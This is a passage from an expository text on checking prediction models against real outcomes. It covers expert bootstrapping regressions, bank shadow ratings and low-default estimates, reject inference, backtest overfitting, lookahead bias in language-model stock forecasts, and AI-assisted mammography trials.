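Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, analyzed a larger collection of 35 studies with 52 tasks and found more modest gains. The model's validity was higher than the judge's in 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in correlation was 0.07. The gain was 0.12 for novices, mostly students, but only 0.03 for experts, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.10. In four weather forecasting tasks it was zero. When Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected for measurement error on a slightly smaller set of tasks, the overall gain rose to 0.23 and experts seemed to benefit more than novices, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the method of analysis. Reviewers also disagree about a study of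 insurance managers, where Armstrong credits the models with small gains over individual managers but Kaufmann and Wittmann list a loss of 0.08.

### The finance studies

In 1978 Ebert and Kruse modeled five analysts who forecast stock returns from 22 pieces of information. According to Armstrong's text, they built each model on 20 securities and tested it on 15 new ones (his summary table has different numbers). The models were more accurate than the analysts in 72% of the comparisons.

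Armstrong finds this surprising because the method broke his rules for building such models. A regression with 22 weights can reproduce 20 judgments exactly, including the analyst's random errors, so it would not remove any noise. Ebert and Kruse avoided this with stepwise regression, which adds variables one at a time and keeps those that improve the fit. But with so few cases, chance largely determines which variables are kept. Five analysts and 15 securities are also too few to establish much about forecasting stocks in general.

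Two years earlier, Libby had published what seemed a clear counterexample, the study in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Half of the firms did go bankrupt, and the officers based their predictions on five financial ratios they had requested. On average, the officers were right about 44.4 firms (74%) and their models about 43.3 (72%). The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers did better than their models. Libby suggested that modeling might not help when highly skilled experts predict a reliable outcome.

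Goldberg reanalyzed the data in 1976 and reversed the result. Many of the ratios were very skewed, with a few firms having far more extreme values than the rest, and such firms strongly influence a regression's weights. A loan officer may regard a ratio of 20 as hardly safer than a ratio of 10, but a regression on the raw numbers treats the step from 10 to 20 as ten times the step from 1 to 2. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions closer to normal and built the models again. This time 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

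Goldberg chose the new scale after Libby's result was known and tested it on the same 60 firms, but rescaling skewed data is routine, and the rescaling did not use the outcomes. Both analyses used the same officers, firms and judgments, so the reversal shows how much a model's validity can depend on the form of its inputs. Someone who built Libby's original models without outcomes to check them against would have had no sign that they were worse than the officers.

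Neither the officers nor their models did especially well. Dawes points out that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly (80%), and only nine officers beat it. This comparison somewhat favors the ratio, because Dawes chose it after the outcomes were known.

In the third study, by Abdel-khalik and El-Sheshai in 1980, models of 28 commercial lending officers were as accurate as the officers at predicting which loans would default. Armstrong notes that a bank could still benefit from using such models, through lower costs and less risk of bias in lending decisions. But the test included only 32 loans, the same ones used to build the models, so a few unusual loans could have hidden a real difference in accuracy in either direction.

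Kaufmann and Wittmann report how much better models of finance professionals correlated with outcomes than the professionals did themselves. The gain was 0.06 for Ebert and Kruse's analysts, 0.03 in Goldberg's reanalysis, and 0.03 in a study of 38 other security analysts. For three loan officers who judged whether firms could repay a loan, the models gained 0.09 for large firms and 0.02 for small ones. These improvements are small but fairly consistent, and the experts themselves made many mistakes.

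### Random slips and shared mistakes

An expert who sees the same case twice may judge it differently because of tiredness, boredom or the preceding case. Goldberg argues that such variation can only lower accuracy. If everything the regression misses is random, *C* is 0 and the expert's validity is *R*ₛ times the model's. For example, if the expert's validity is 0.40 and *R*ₛ is 0.8, the model's validity is 0.50.

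Repeated judgments can be used to estimate how much accuracy a model could gain by removing experts' inconsistency. Libby gave the loan officers ten of the 60 firms a second time, and they repeated their first answer in 89% of cases. If each officer has a usual answer for every firm and departs from it at random, equally often for all firms, then departures in about 6% of judgments would produce this rate of repetition. The officers' usual answers would then be right for about 77% of firms, compared with 74% for the answers they actually gave. A model that reproduced their usual answers perfectly would therefore be about three percentage points more accurate than the officers. Some officers judged the repeated firms in the same sitting and may have remembered their first answers, in which case the possible gain is larger.

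A regression, however, includes experts' shared mistakes as part of their policy. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 mental patients would become violent. The psychiatrists associated violence with suspiciousness (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness had almost no relation to actual assaults (−0.03). A regression on their predictions would also give suspiciousness too much weight.

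Removing the noise can even make predictions worse. If an expert's judgments have a correlation of −0.40 with the outcome and the residuals are random, an *R*ₛ of 0.8 gives the model a correlation of −0.50 with the outcome. Armstrong gives the example of journal reviewers who are biased against surprising findings. A consistent model of these reviewers would never accept such work, while their own inconsistency gives it some chance of acceptance.

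Camerer (1981) argued in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* that a model of an expert's judgments is slightly more accurate than the expert under almost any realistic conditions, and that people can therefore use such models "blindly" where outcomes are missing. Even if this is right, a model can improve on a poor expert and still be poor. The model of Goldberg's least accurate clinician improved on the clinician's accuracy by 0.02 and was still nearly useless.

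The study in Armstrong's table where the model did worse than the experts challenges Camerer's conclusion more directly. *Making decisions from an interview* (Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman, 2000) studied 26,197 men conscripted into the Israeli military. After a structured interview, the interviewer rated each man on six traits and rated his overall chance of success from 1 to 5. Armstrong reports that models of the interviewers correlated at 0.216 with disciplinary offenses such as desertion over the next three years, compared with 0.230 for the interviewers' overall ratings. The difference is small, but with so many conscripts it is probably not due to chance.

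Armstrong's explanation is that the interviewers gave higher overall ratings to men they considered independent, although there is little reason to expect independent men to commit fewer offenses. The models applied this rule to everyone. The outcome may also have been a poor match for what the interviewers were judging, since a soldier can avoid punishment without being a success.

Another possibility is that the interviewers noticed something about the men that the six ratings did not record. Ganzach and colleagues found that combining the ratings by formula was more accurate than overall judgment, and that using both was most accurate. Adding the interviewers' overall judgment would not have helped if the formula had already contained everything they knew. The comparison with Armstrong's figures suggests that the problem was the weights copied from the interviewers, not the use of a formula.

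### Dawes changes his mind

In 1971, Dawes explained the success of these models much as Goldberg did, arguing that experts follow valid principles unreliably and that the model extracts those principles. He retracted this explanation the next year in a talk, *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), saying "I was wrong." At his request, an assistant had built 10,000 models with random weights for each task. Only the direction of each weight was fixed in advance, so that higher test scores, for instance, always counted in an applicant's favor. The table gives average correlations with the outcome.

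| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of PhD students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
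| Value of drawn ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did better than the models of the judges on three of the five tasks, and equal weights did better on all five. Dawes concluded that the gain might come from adding up relevant cues consistently rather than from the experts' particular weights. Sums with quite different weights often give similar results. For example, if two cues are uncorrelated, a total that counts the first cue double has a correlation of 0.80 with one that counts the second double. The experts still have to choose relevant cues and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted outcome. Random weights would not have helped a corn scorecard whose features were unrelated to yield.

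When a simple model of an expert predicts outcomes well, this is weak evidence that it has captured the expert's skill, because a model with arbitrary weights might have done as well. Close agreement with the expert's judgments is also weak evidence. Dawes thought linear models were "lousy models of human judgment" because they fit people's judgments too easily, regardless of how people make them.

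### Broken legs and other new inputs

A bettor at the track can see an injury like Meehl's broken leg, but a model of past races has no data on it. Because the injury is not among the cues, it can enter Goldberg's formula only through *C*, in the second term. But *C* is an average over all the cases in the study, so a rare event hardly affects it. Suppose one horse in 200 has a visible injury, and the model is wrong about every such horse while the expert is right. This gives the expert an advantage of half a percentage point, and a test on 60 horses would have about a 74% chance of including no injured horse. If the model were then used at a track where one horse in five was injured, the same errors would put it 20 points behind the expert.

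The early studies were also poorly designed to detect broken-leg cases. As Dawes explains, the judge and the model worked from the same coded information, and researchers left out anything a clinician might have noticed in person. The loan officers saw five ratios for each firm, but they would not have seen a news report that its main factory had burned down. Most of the experts never had a chance to see a broken-leg case, which is partly why, as Armstrong writes, no researchers had found such cases to be a serious problem.

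Interview studies, which gave the experts more to notice, had mixed results. The military interviewers did slightly better than their models. In a company study, three interviewers rated 120 applicants from taped interviews, and the researchers compared the ratings with supervisors' reports on the 57 who were hired. Two interviewers did much worse than their models, and the third tied. But the interviewers' predictions correlated on average only about 0.06 with performance, so there was little sign that they had noticed anything useful.

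Armstrong suggests using a model until something important changes, and then overriding or rebuilding it, but someone has to notice the change. A bettor who checks a formula's advice at the track can do so, but people usually run an imitator on thousands of cases because nobody has time to look at them. People may also override a model too readily. Dawes recalls that a hospital in Michigan stopped using Goldberg's formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although no clinician had been shown to do better on that task.

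### From regressions to flexible models

Most of these regressions used between 3 and 22 cues and could only add them up. A neural network or a large language model can represent almost any pattern in an expert's judgments, which changes both terms of Goldberg's formula.

A flexible model should do better than a regression when an expert's skill lies in recognizing combinations of scores, because it can capture that skill and a regression can't. Suppose the expert saw only the cues given to the model, and the model captured everything systematic in how the expert used them and nothing else. The remaining variation in the expert's judgments would be noise, so the model would always be at least as accurate as the expert, provided the expert's validity was positive. But the model would also copy the expert's more complicated mistakes, which a weighted sum would have left out. With too few labeled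 cases, a flexible model could also reproduce the expert's random errors, as a regression with 22 weights could have done with Ebert and Kruse's 20 securities.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested the same mechanism in chess. They trained language models to continue the records of human games, without giving them the rules or the players' ratings. Each model assigns a probability to every possible next move, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each move about as often as the players did, including blunders. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move, which amounts to a majority vote among the players.

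At a temperature near 0, models trained only on chess players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 reached a rating of about 1500. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that only reproduces the players' mix of moves can't do better than the best of them. Lowering the temperature helps because weak players blunder in different ways, so the best move is often the most common one. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, a lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, and much of that gain came from a small number of positions.

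A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues found less variety in these players' moves, which they think is why. Random errors may explain the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000. Many of the stronger players presumably share the same remaining mistakes, which a vote cannot remove.

These results extend Goldberg's finding to a far more complicated model, but not to new kinds of cases. Most chess positions after the opening were new to the models, but they came from the same game under the same rules, and the theory assumes that test conditions match training conditions. A regression is easy to inspect. Anyone could see from the weights of Hughes's model that it gave higher scores to longer ears, and could predict how it would score an ear longer than any in the data. Nobody can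 predict a large network's response to an unfamiliar case by reading its weights in this way.

A judge model that has only been prompted resembles the regressions even less. It has not been fitted to the experts' judgments, so its departures from them do not simply come from averaging out the experts' random errors, and the lens model argument gives no reason to expect those departures to improve accuracy. Its one advantage over the regressions is that it can read the whole file. If a veterinarian's note mentions a broken leg, a language model may take it into account even though nobody coded injuries as a variable. But if no labeled case contained such a note, the labels cannot be used to check whether the model will give it the right weight.

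## Later outcomes in lending and investing

Analysts at rating agencies such as Moody's and S&P grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. The agencies rate only some of the companies a bank lends to, and the bank has little data of its own to build a model from because large companies rarely default. It can instead fit a model to the agencies' ratings and use it to rate the remaining companies. Bankers call this a shadow rating model.

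### Shadow ratings

Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, begins its own credit assessments similarly, by replicating external ratings from financial ratios. It assumes that every company has a "true" credit assessment that no one can observe directly but that can be estimated by combining several rating sources. Like a panel of experts, though, the sources may share errors.

The European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area. In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) asks a bank to take all reasonable steps to show how well a shadow rating model predicts defaults among the companies the bank uses it on. If there are too few defaults, the bank should at least show how well the model predicts the agencies' ratings. This fallback measures fidelity instead of validity, and only on companies that have ratings. Those companies tend to be larger, because companies mostly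 seek a rating to sell bonds. The ECB therefore also asks for evidence that the data behind the model represent the bank's actual borrowers.

A bank's model may predict defaults poorly even if it predicts ratings well and ratings predict defaults. As with the corn judges, two of these correlations don't determine the third. If the model's correlation with ratings is 0.9 and the ratings' correlation with defaults is 0.5, the model's correlation with defaults could be as low as 0.07. For unrated companies, the bank doesn't know either of the first two correlations.

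Franz and Lawrenz, in *Benchmarking low-default portfolios to third-party ratings*, describe three ways to compare a model with a rating agency: whether the model separates safe borrowers from risky ones, whether its average risk level is similar to the agency's, and whether any individual differences are unreasonably large. The Basel Committee's *Studies on the Validation of Internal Rating Systems* (2005), a collection of research papers by bank supervisors, describes limits to such comparisons. Some banks compared their ratings of small businesses with S&P's scale of about 20 grades, but that scale may be too fine for small businesses, which may also default for different reasons than the companies S&P rates. According to the chapter on benchmarking, agreement with an agency counts as indirect validation only if the bank can show that its own model of default is equivalent to the agency's,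 and the tools to show this did not yet exist.

### Portfolios with almost no defaults

Loans to governments, banks and very large companies can go for years without a default. Suppose a model gives each of 800 borrowers a 0.1% chance of defaulting within a year. If the model is right and the borrowers default independently, the chance of a year with no defaults is 45%. If the true risk is twice as high, the chance is still 20%, so one year without defaults is weak evidence for the model.

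Even several years of high defaults would not show whether a rating system is sound, because defaults cluster in recessions. According to the Basel Committee studies, tests that assume independent defaults often reject good rating systems, while tests that allow for clustering detect only fairly obvious errors.

*Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes a cautious method for estimating the probability of default in portfolios with few or no defaults. *Probabilistic Overview of Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Grigutis, 2023) calls the method widely used. The method applies the reasoning behind the zero-error bound for audits to several rating grades at once. In Pluto and Tasche's example, a bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, 400 in B and 300 in C, and none has defaulted. The only assumption about the grades is that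 A is no riskier than B, and B no riskier than C.

The highest risk that A could have under this assumption is the same risk as B and C. We can then treat all 800 borrowers as one group, in which the chance of no defaults is (1 − *p*)⁸⁰⁰. At 90% confidence, the upper limit is the *p* that makes this chance 10%:

*p* = 1 − 0.1^(1/800) = 0.29%.

For B, the most cautious assumption is that B and C are equally risky, so the calculation uses their combined 700 borrowers. The risk of C has no upper limit, so its calculation uses only its own 300. The last column repeats the calculation for a year with two defaults in B and one in C.

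| Grade | Borrowers | Borrowers used | Upper limit, no defaults | Upper limit, three defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 800 | 0.29% | 0.83% |
| B | 400 | 700 | 0.33% | 0.95% |
| C | 300 | 300 | 0.76% | 1.29% |

These limits depend on choices that can't be settled from the data. With no defaults, the limit for A is 0.09% at 50% confidence and 0.86% at 99.9%. Pluto and Tasche think a confidence level below 95% is more suitable, but they base this only on intuition. The limit for C at 90% confidence rises from 0.76% to 1.89% if defaults are assumed to cluster, with the lowest correlation that international bank rules used for companies.

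The method also relies on the ranking of the grades. If we knew nothing about how A compared with B and C, A's 100 borrowers alone would give a limit of 2.28%, about eight times as high. When the ranking comes from a shadow rating model, the bank needs to validate the ranking too, and it can't test it on a portfolio without defaults. If the model put the riskiest borrowers in A, the low limit for A would be wrong.

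The Basel Committee's *Credit risk* (2026) guidelines list other options for a bank with few defaults. It can pool data with other banks, merge rating grades, use an upper limit in place of the estimate, or compare its ratings with agency ratings, expert judgments or market prices such as bond spreads (the extra interest investors demand from riskier borrowers). Pooling adds real outcomes, provided the other banks' borrowers are similar. Bond spreads add the views of people with money at stake, although investors also read agency ratings. Comparing a shadow rating model with more expert judgments mainly measures fidelity again.

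### Applicants the lender refused

Consumer lenders see many defaults, but only among people they lent to. They never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose a bank fits a model to its loan officers' decisions, and the model disagrees with the officers on 200 applicants. The officers approved 100 applicants the model would have refused, and the bank can wait to see how many repay. The officers refused the other 100, whom the model would have approved, so the bank will never learn how many would have repaid. It can therefore count the bad loans the model would have avoided, but not the ones the model would have added.

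Reject inference is a group of methods for correcting a model for these missing outcomes. Many assume covariate shift, which here means that applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to repay, whether or not the lender approved them. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". The assumption is reasonable if a lender decides by a fixed formula using only the recorded details. Even then, reweighting can't help with kinds of applicant the lender never approved.

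Loan officers often notice things that are not in the file. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, and an officer meets them all. The officer approves 60, of whom 10% default, and refuses 40, of whom 35% would have defaulted. A model trained only on the files and the outcomes of approved loans will predict a 10% default rate for all 100 applicants, but 20% would default if all were approved. This error is larger when the officer is better at judging who will default.

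A lender can get the missing outcomes by approving some applicants at random, much as a spot-check audit gets labels for random cases. Few lenders have done so. In *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues name only three earlier papers with comparable data, all by Banasik, Crook and colleagues. Their own data came from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applicants at random. Borrowers fell at least three months behind on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way.

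Monedo normally approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If conditions were otherwise similar, these figures imply that 73% to 84% of refused applicants would have failed to repay. Monedo's scoring system could therefore distinguish good applicants from bad ones, but the company also refused many people who would have repaid.

Kozodoi and colleagues used the random sample to test several kinds of reject inference. The table gives the share of bad loans among the applicants ranked safest by each model, averaged over approval rates from 20% to 40%.

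| Treatment of refused applicants | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 23.9% |
| Assume that none would have repaid | 31.4% |
| Assign outcomes at assumed default rates | 24.0% |
| Model approval and repayment together | 23.8% |
| Reweight the approved applicants | 23.5% |
| Assign outcomes only to selected applicants | 22.1% |

Kozodoi and colleagues developed the last method themselves. It excludes refused applicants who are very unlike the approved ones or nearly the same as them, and assigns outcomes only where a simple model is confident. It reduced bad loans by less than two percentage points, and the researchers conclude that reject inference has modest potential.

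They found that correcting the test helped more than correcting the model. In a simulation, testing a model on approved applicants suggested that 1.4% of its loans would go bad, but the figure was 21% on a representative group. With Monedo's data, they measured how often a model scored a bad loan worse than a good one. The true figure was about 80%. Estimates from approved applicants typically missed it by 12 points, and reweighting did no better.

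The correction gives each refused applicant a random outcome, based on the default probability from an existing scoring model, and then calculates the new model's accuracy. It repeats this many times and averages the results. Its typical error was about one point. The method depends on the old model's probabilities for refused applicants being roughly right, which Monedo could check only because it had approved some applicants at random. In simulations, even quite poor probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring refused applicants did, but the estimates became less accurate when approval depended on facts missing from the data. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so the correction may work less well for a model of loan officers.

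### Noisy outcomes in investing

Investors don't have the selective labels problem, because a stock has a return whether or not anyone chose to buy it. But chance affects returns so much that it takes many returns to show whether a strategy works.

The usual measure of a strategy is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy that earns 5% a year more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5. After *T* years, the standard error of the average return is the standard deviation divided by √*T*. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore

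*t* = Sharpe ratio × √*T*.

Researchers commonly require a t-statistic of about 2 before they rule out chance. With an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5, reaching that takes 16 years of returns, because *t* is the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. Using monthly returns wouldn't shorten the test, because there would be 12 times as many returns but the monthly Sharpe ratio would be smaller by a factor of √12, which leaves *t* unchanged.

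A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has only about an even chance of reaching *t* = 2 after 16 years, because its measured ratio will fall below 0.5 about half the time. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 32 years. A model that imitates a skilled investor could therefore be useful for a whole career without passing the test, and markets may change in the meantime. Very strong strategies are much easier to confirm, since one with a Sharpe ratio of 2 has the same even chance after only one year.

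### Trying many models on the same history

Instead of waiting for future returns, researchers test strategies on past returns, which they call backtesting. They can easily run hundreds of backtests and keep the best strategy. Choosing a strategy that fits chance patterns in one historical period is called backtest overfitting.

Suppose a researcher tests 100 strategies that have no skill and whose results are independent. Each has about a 2.3% chance of a t-statistic above 2, so the chance that at least one exceeds 2 is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. The best of the 100 will have a t-statistic of about 2.5 on average, which corresponds to a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 over 16 years or 1.1 over five years. Anyone who didn't know about the other 99 strategies would think a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 was excellent.

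To bring the chance of any false success back to 2.3%, the researcher would have to require a t-statistic of about 3.5. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would then need about 49 years of returns. The correction is smaller if the strategies are similar, but the researcher still has to count every attempt. With a language model, each prompt change tested on the same returns is another attempt.

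A researcher can also set aside some years and use them only once, to test the final strategy. This test is weaker when the researcher remembers which industries did well in those years, because the researcher may already have chosen a strategy that favors them. A language model's training data may describe those years in far more detail than the researcher remembers.

### Outcomes in the training text

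When people test a language model on past events, its training text usually includes news written after those events. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, give the example of Kodak, whose stock rose as much as 318% on July 29, 2020, the day after it announced a government loan to make drug ingredients. They gave Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, and asked whether the stock had gone up or down. The model assigned "up" a probability of 99.99%. If it predicts a rise when shown the headline about the loan, we can't tell whether it inferred the rise from the news or recalled it from its training text.

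They turned this question into a general test:

1. For each company and date, ask the model whether the stock went up or down, with "unknown" as a third option and no news in the prompt.
2. Add the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall score. A score near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a score near 0 means it doesn't.
3. Ask the model separately for a forecast based on the headline, and check whether the forecasts are more accurate where the recall score is high.

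Average recall was well above zero for the years in the training data and fell almost to zero after the data ended in December 2023. Within those years, a forecast one step more favorable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. This effect was about a third larger when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, recall made no significant difference.

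Events that get heavy coverage may also have more informative headlines, which could produce some of the same pattern without any leakage. But answers to the recall question also predicted returns, with a t-statistic of 3.5, even though the question contained no headline. This is hard to explain unless the model had learned some of the outcomes. The 2024 result is weaker evidence, because recall was too close to zero that year to make much difference.

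Removing company names from the prompt is a common precaution, but Gao and colleagues warn that the model may still recognize the event from other details. Testing only on events after the training data ends avoids leakage altogether, though few such events are available for a recent model. One year of returns is enough to confirm a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 2, but far too little for one with a ratio of 0.5.

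Another solution is to train models only on text from before a fixed date. *DatedGPT* (2026) compared the stock picks such models made from the news with those of versions that had also seen later text. With later text, the Sharpe ratio rose from 3.20 to 3.65 for DatedGPT, from 3.37 to 3.52 for PIT-4B, and from 0.86 to 1.46 for a fine-tuned version of PIT-4B. ChronoGPT, which performed poorly overall, did not show this pattern. Leakage therefore accounted for little of the two strong results but about two-fifths of the fine-tuned model's weaker one. Training a separate model for each date is expensive, and it doesn't measure leakage in the commercial models that most people use.

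### What US supervisors ask for

In April 2026, US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew guidance from 1997 on examining credit scoring models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "outcomes analysis", which means comparing a model's outputs with what later happened. It adds that when a model relies substantially on expert judgment, this comparison helps to evaluate that judgment.

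The guidance has no separate procedure for late or missing outcomes. It says that the timing and type of validation will depend on the available data, and mentions comparison with other models as one practical way to assess a model's design. If a bank has to use a model before validating it, the guidance recommends paying more attention to the model's limitations, informing the people concerned, and adding controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. The guidance is less specific than the Basel Committee guidelines on portfolios with few defaults or the ECB's instructions for shadow ratings.

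The US guidance is not binding, and regulators expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI because regulators consider the technology new and fast-changing. A small regression fitted to loan officers' decisions could therefore fall under the guidance, while a language model prompted to make the same decisions would not. The Federal Reserve leaves the controls for such a model to the bank's risk management. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators planned to ask for public input on AI models, including generative ones.

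## Later outcomes in medicine and in judging research

A hospital can measure a model's fidelity in a day by comparing its reading of a scan with a radiologist's. Measuring its validity requires comparing the reading with what the patient is later found to have, which takes a biopsy (a laboratory examination of a tissue sample) or years of follow-up. The radiologists who read the scans usually also decide who gets a biopsy.

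### Cancers found at screening and cancers found later

In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023), Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on 249,402 mammograms (breast X-rays) from southern Denmark. Two radiologists had read each one, and a third had settled disagreements. Follow-up tests on women with abnormal results had found 1,475 cancers. Cancer registries showed another 558 cancers diagnosed between that screening and the next, known as interval cancers.

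The researchers set the system's threshold so that it wrongly flagged as many healthy women as the first radiologist did. The table shows the share of cancers that each flagged.

| Cancers | Number | First radiologist | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 1,475 | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval cancers | 558 | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| All | 2,033 | 63.5% | 62.6% |

The difference could easily be due to chance when all cancers are counted, but counting only those found at screening would make the radiologists look clearly better.

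A cancer counts as found at screening only if the radiologists asked the woman to return. The first radiologist took part in that decision and the AI system did not, so the first row favors the radiologist. The second row favors the system because it consists mostly of cancers the radiologists missed. The last row is the fairest comparison, though it may still favor the radiologists slightly. Nobody did a biopsy when the system flagged a woman the radiologists had cleared, so if she had a slow-growing cancer that surfaced after the follow-up ended, the system's flag would count as a false alarm.

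Scoring the system by its agreement with the radiologists would have been a worse test. Most of the 117 interval cancers it flagged would have counted as false positives, because the radiologists had called those mammograms normal.

The choice of standard can also determine whether an update looks worthwhile. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a model that scores mammograms up to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to 44.5% of interval cancers, compared with 45.0% for the older version. The update made the model better at finding cancers that radiologists already find, with no sign that it found more of the ones they miss.

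### Verification bias

Verification bias arises when a test's result affects who gets the examination that would confirm it. If doctors biopsy only the patients a model has flagged, they never find the cases it missed, so its sensitivity appears to be 100%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 patients are ill, and a model flags 60 of the ill patients and 440 healthy ones. Doctors biopsy everyone the model flagged, as well as 5% of the others for unrelated reasons.

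| Patients | Ill | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 60 | 440 |
| Not flagged, biopsy | 2 | 473 |
| Not flagged, no biopsy | 38 | 8,987 |

The model's true sensitivity is 60%, but it appears to be 97% because the hospital knows of only 62 ill patients, and the model flagged 60 of them. The model's specificity appears to be 52%, because it cleared 473 of the 913 healthy patients who had a biopsy. Its true specificity is 96%, since it cleared 9,460 of all 9,900 healthy patients.

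If the 5% are in effect a random sample, reweighting can correct both figures. Each unflagged patient who had a biopsy then represents 20 patients, so the two ill ones represent 40, and the estimated sensitivity is 60/(60 + 40), or 60%. This estimate depends heavily on those two patients. It would have been 75% with one ill patient among those biopsied and 43% with four. The estimate would also tend to be too low if doctors had chosen the 5% because of symptoms, since ill patients would then be overrepresented in the sample.

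Hospitals can recover many of the missing outcomes by waiting, because untreated disease often becomes apparent later. Lenders face a similar problem with selective labels, but waiting doesn't help them because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

A model's measured accuracy can change a great deal when researchers wait for later outcomes. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a Google system on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK, where screening takes place every three years. When they counted only the 876 cancers found at the original screening, the system's sensitivity was 91.3%. When they followed the women for 39 months and added 336 interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings) and 789 cancers found at the next screening, sensitivity fell to 54.1%, still better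 than the first radiologist's 43.7% by the same standard.

The true sensitivity may lie between the two figures, because some of the cancers found three years later may have been invisible, or absent, at the first screening. Scoring against follow-up can also reward lucky guesses. In about 14% of the next-round cancers that the system caught, it had failed to mark the correct breast. Local databases were also missing some interval cancers, so the researchers added known cases until each screening service matched its reported rate.

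### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a system sorted the mammograms by risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers over the next two years. The counts in the table come from the journal's press release, which ecancer published as *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

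| | With AI support | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Missed cancers were found in the same way in both groups, so verification bias should hardly affect the comparison of interval cancers. The trial aimed to show that the rate of interval cancers was no more than 20% higher with AI support, and it narrowly succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher with AI support. The trial therefore did not establish the 12% reduction claimed in the press release.

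The improvement in sensitivity is also less impressive than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of known cancers that screening found, so finding more cancers raises it even if screening misses just as many. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and the rest from the 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm.

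The first women joined in April 2021, and the main result came out almost five years later, in January 2026. Earlier reports could only cover what happened at the screening. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The trial tested version 1.7 of the system Transpara, apparently the older of the two versions in the comparison above. A hospital buying the newer version would have to assume the result carries over. The trial tested a model working with radiologists, so it doesn't show how well the model would perform alone.

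Hospitals have to monitor a model long before such outcomes are known. Kelly and colleagues ran their system at 12 London sites from late 2023, without affecting anyone's care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first radiologists to read the scans flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had set the system's thresholds using scans from around 2016, and both the scanning machines and the radiologists' habits had changed since then.

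They had no follow-up data yet, so after about two weeks they adjusted the thresholds to bring the system's flagging rate closer to the radiologists'. This was a sensible precaution, but it temporarily substituted fidelity for validity. If the radiologists had been flagging too few women, the adjustment would have pushed the system toward the same mistake.

### Knowledge missing from the inputs

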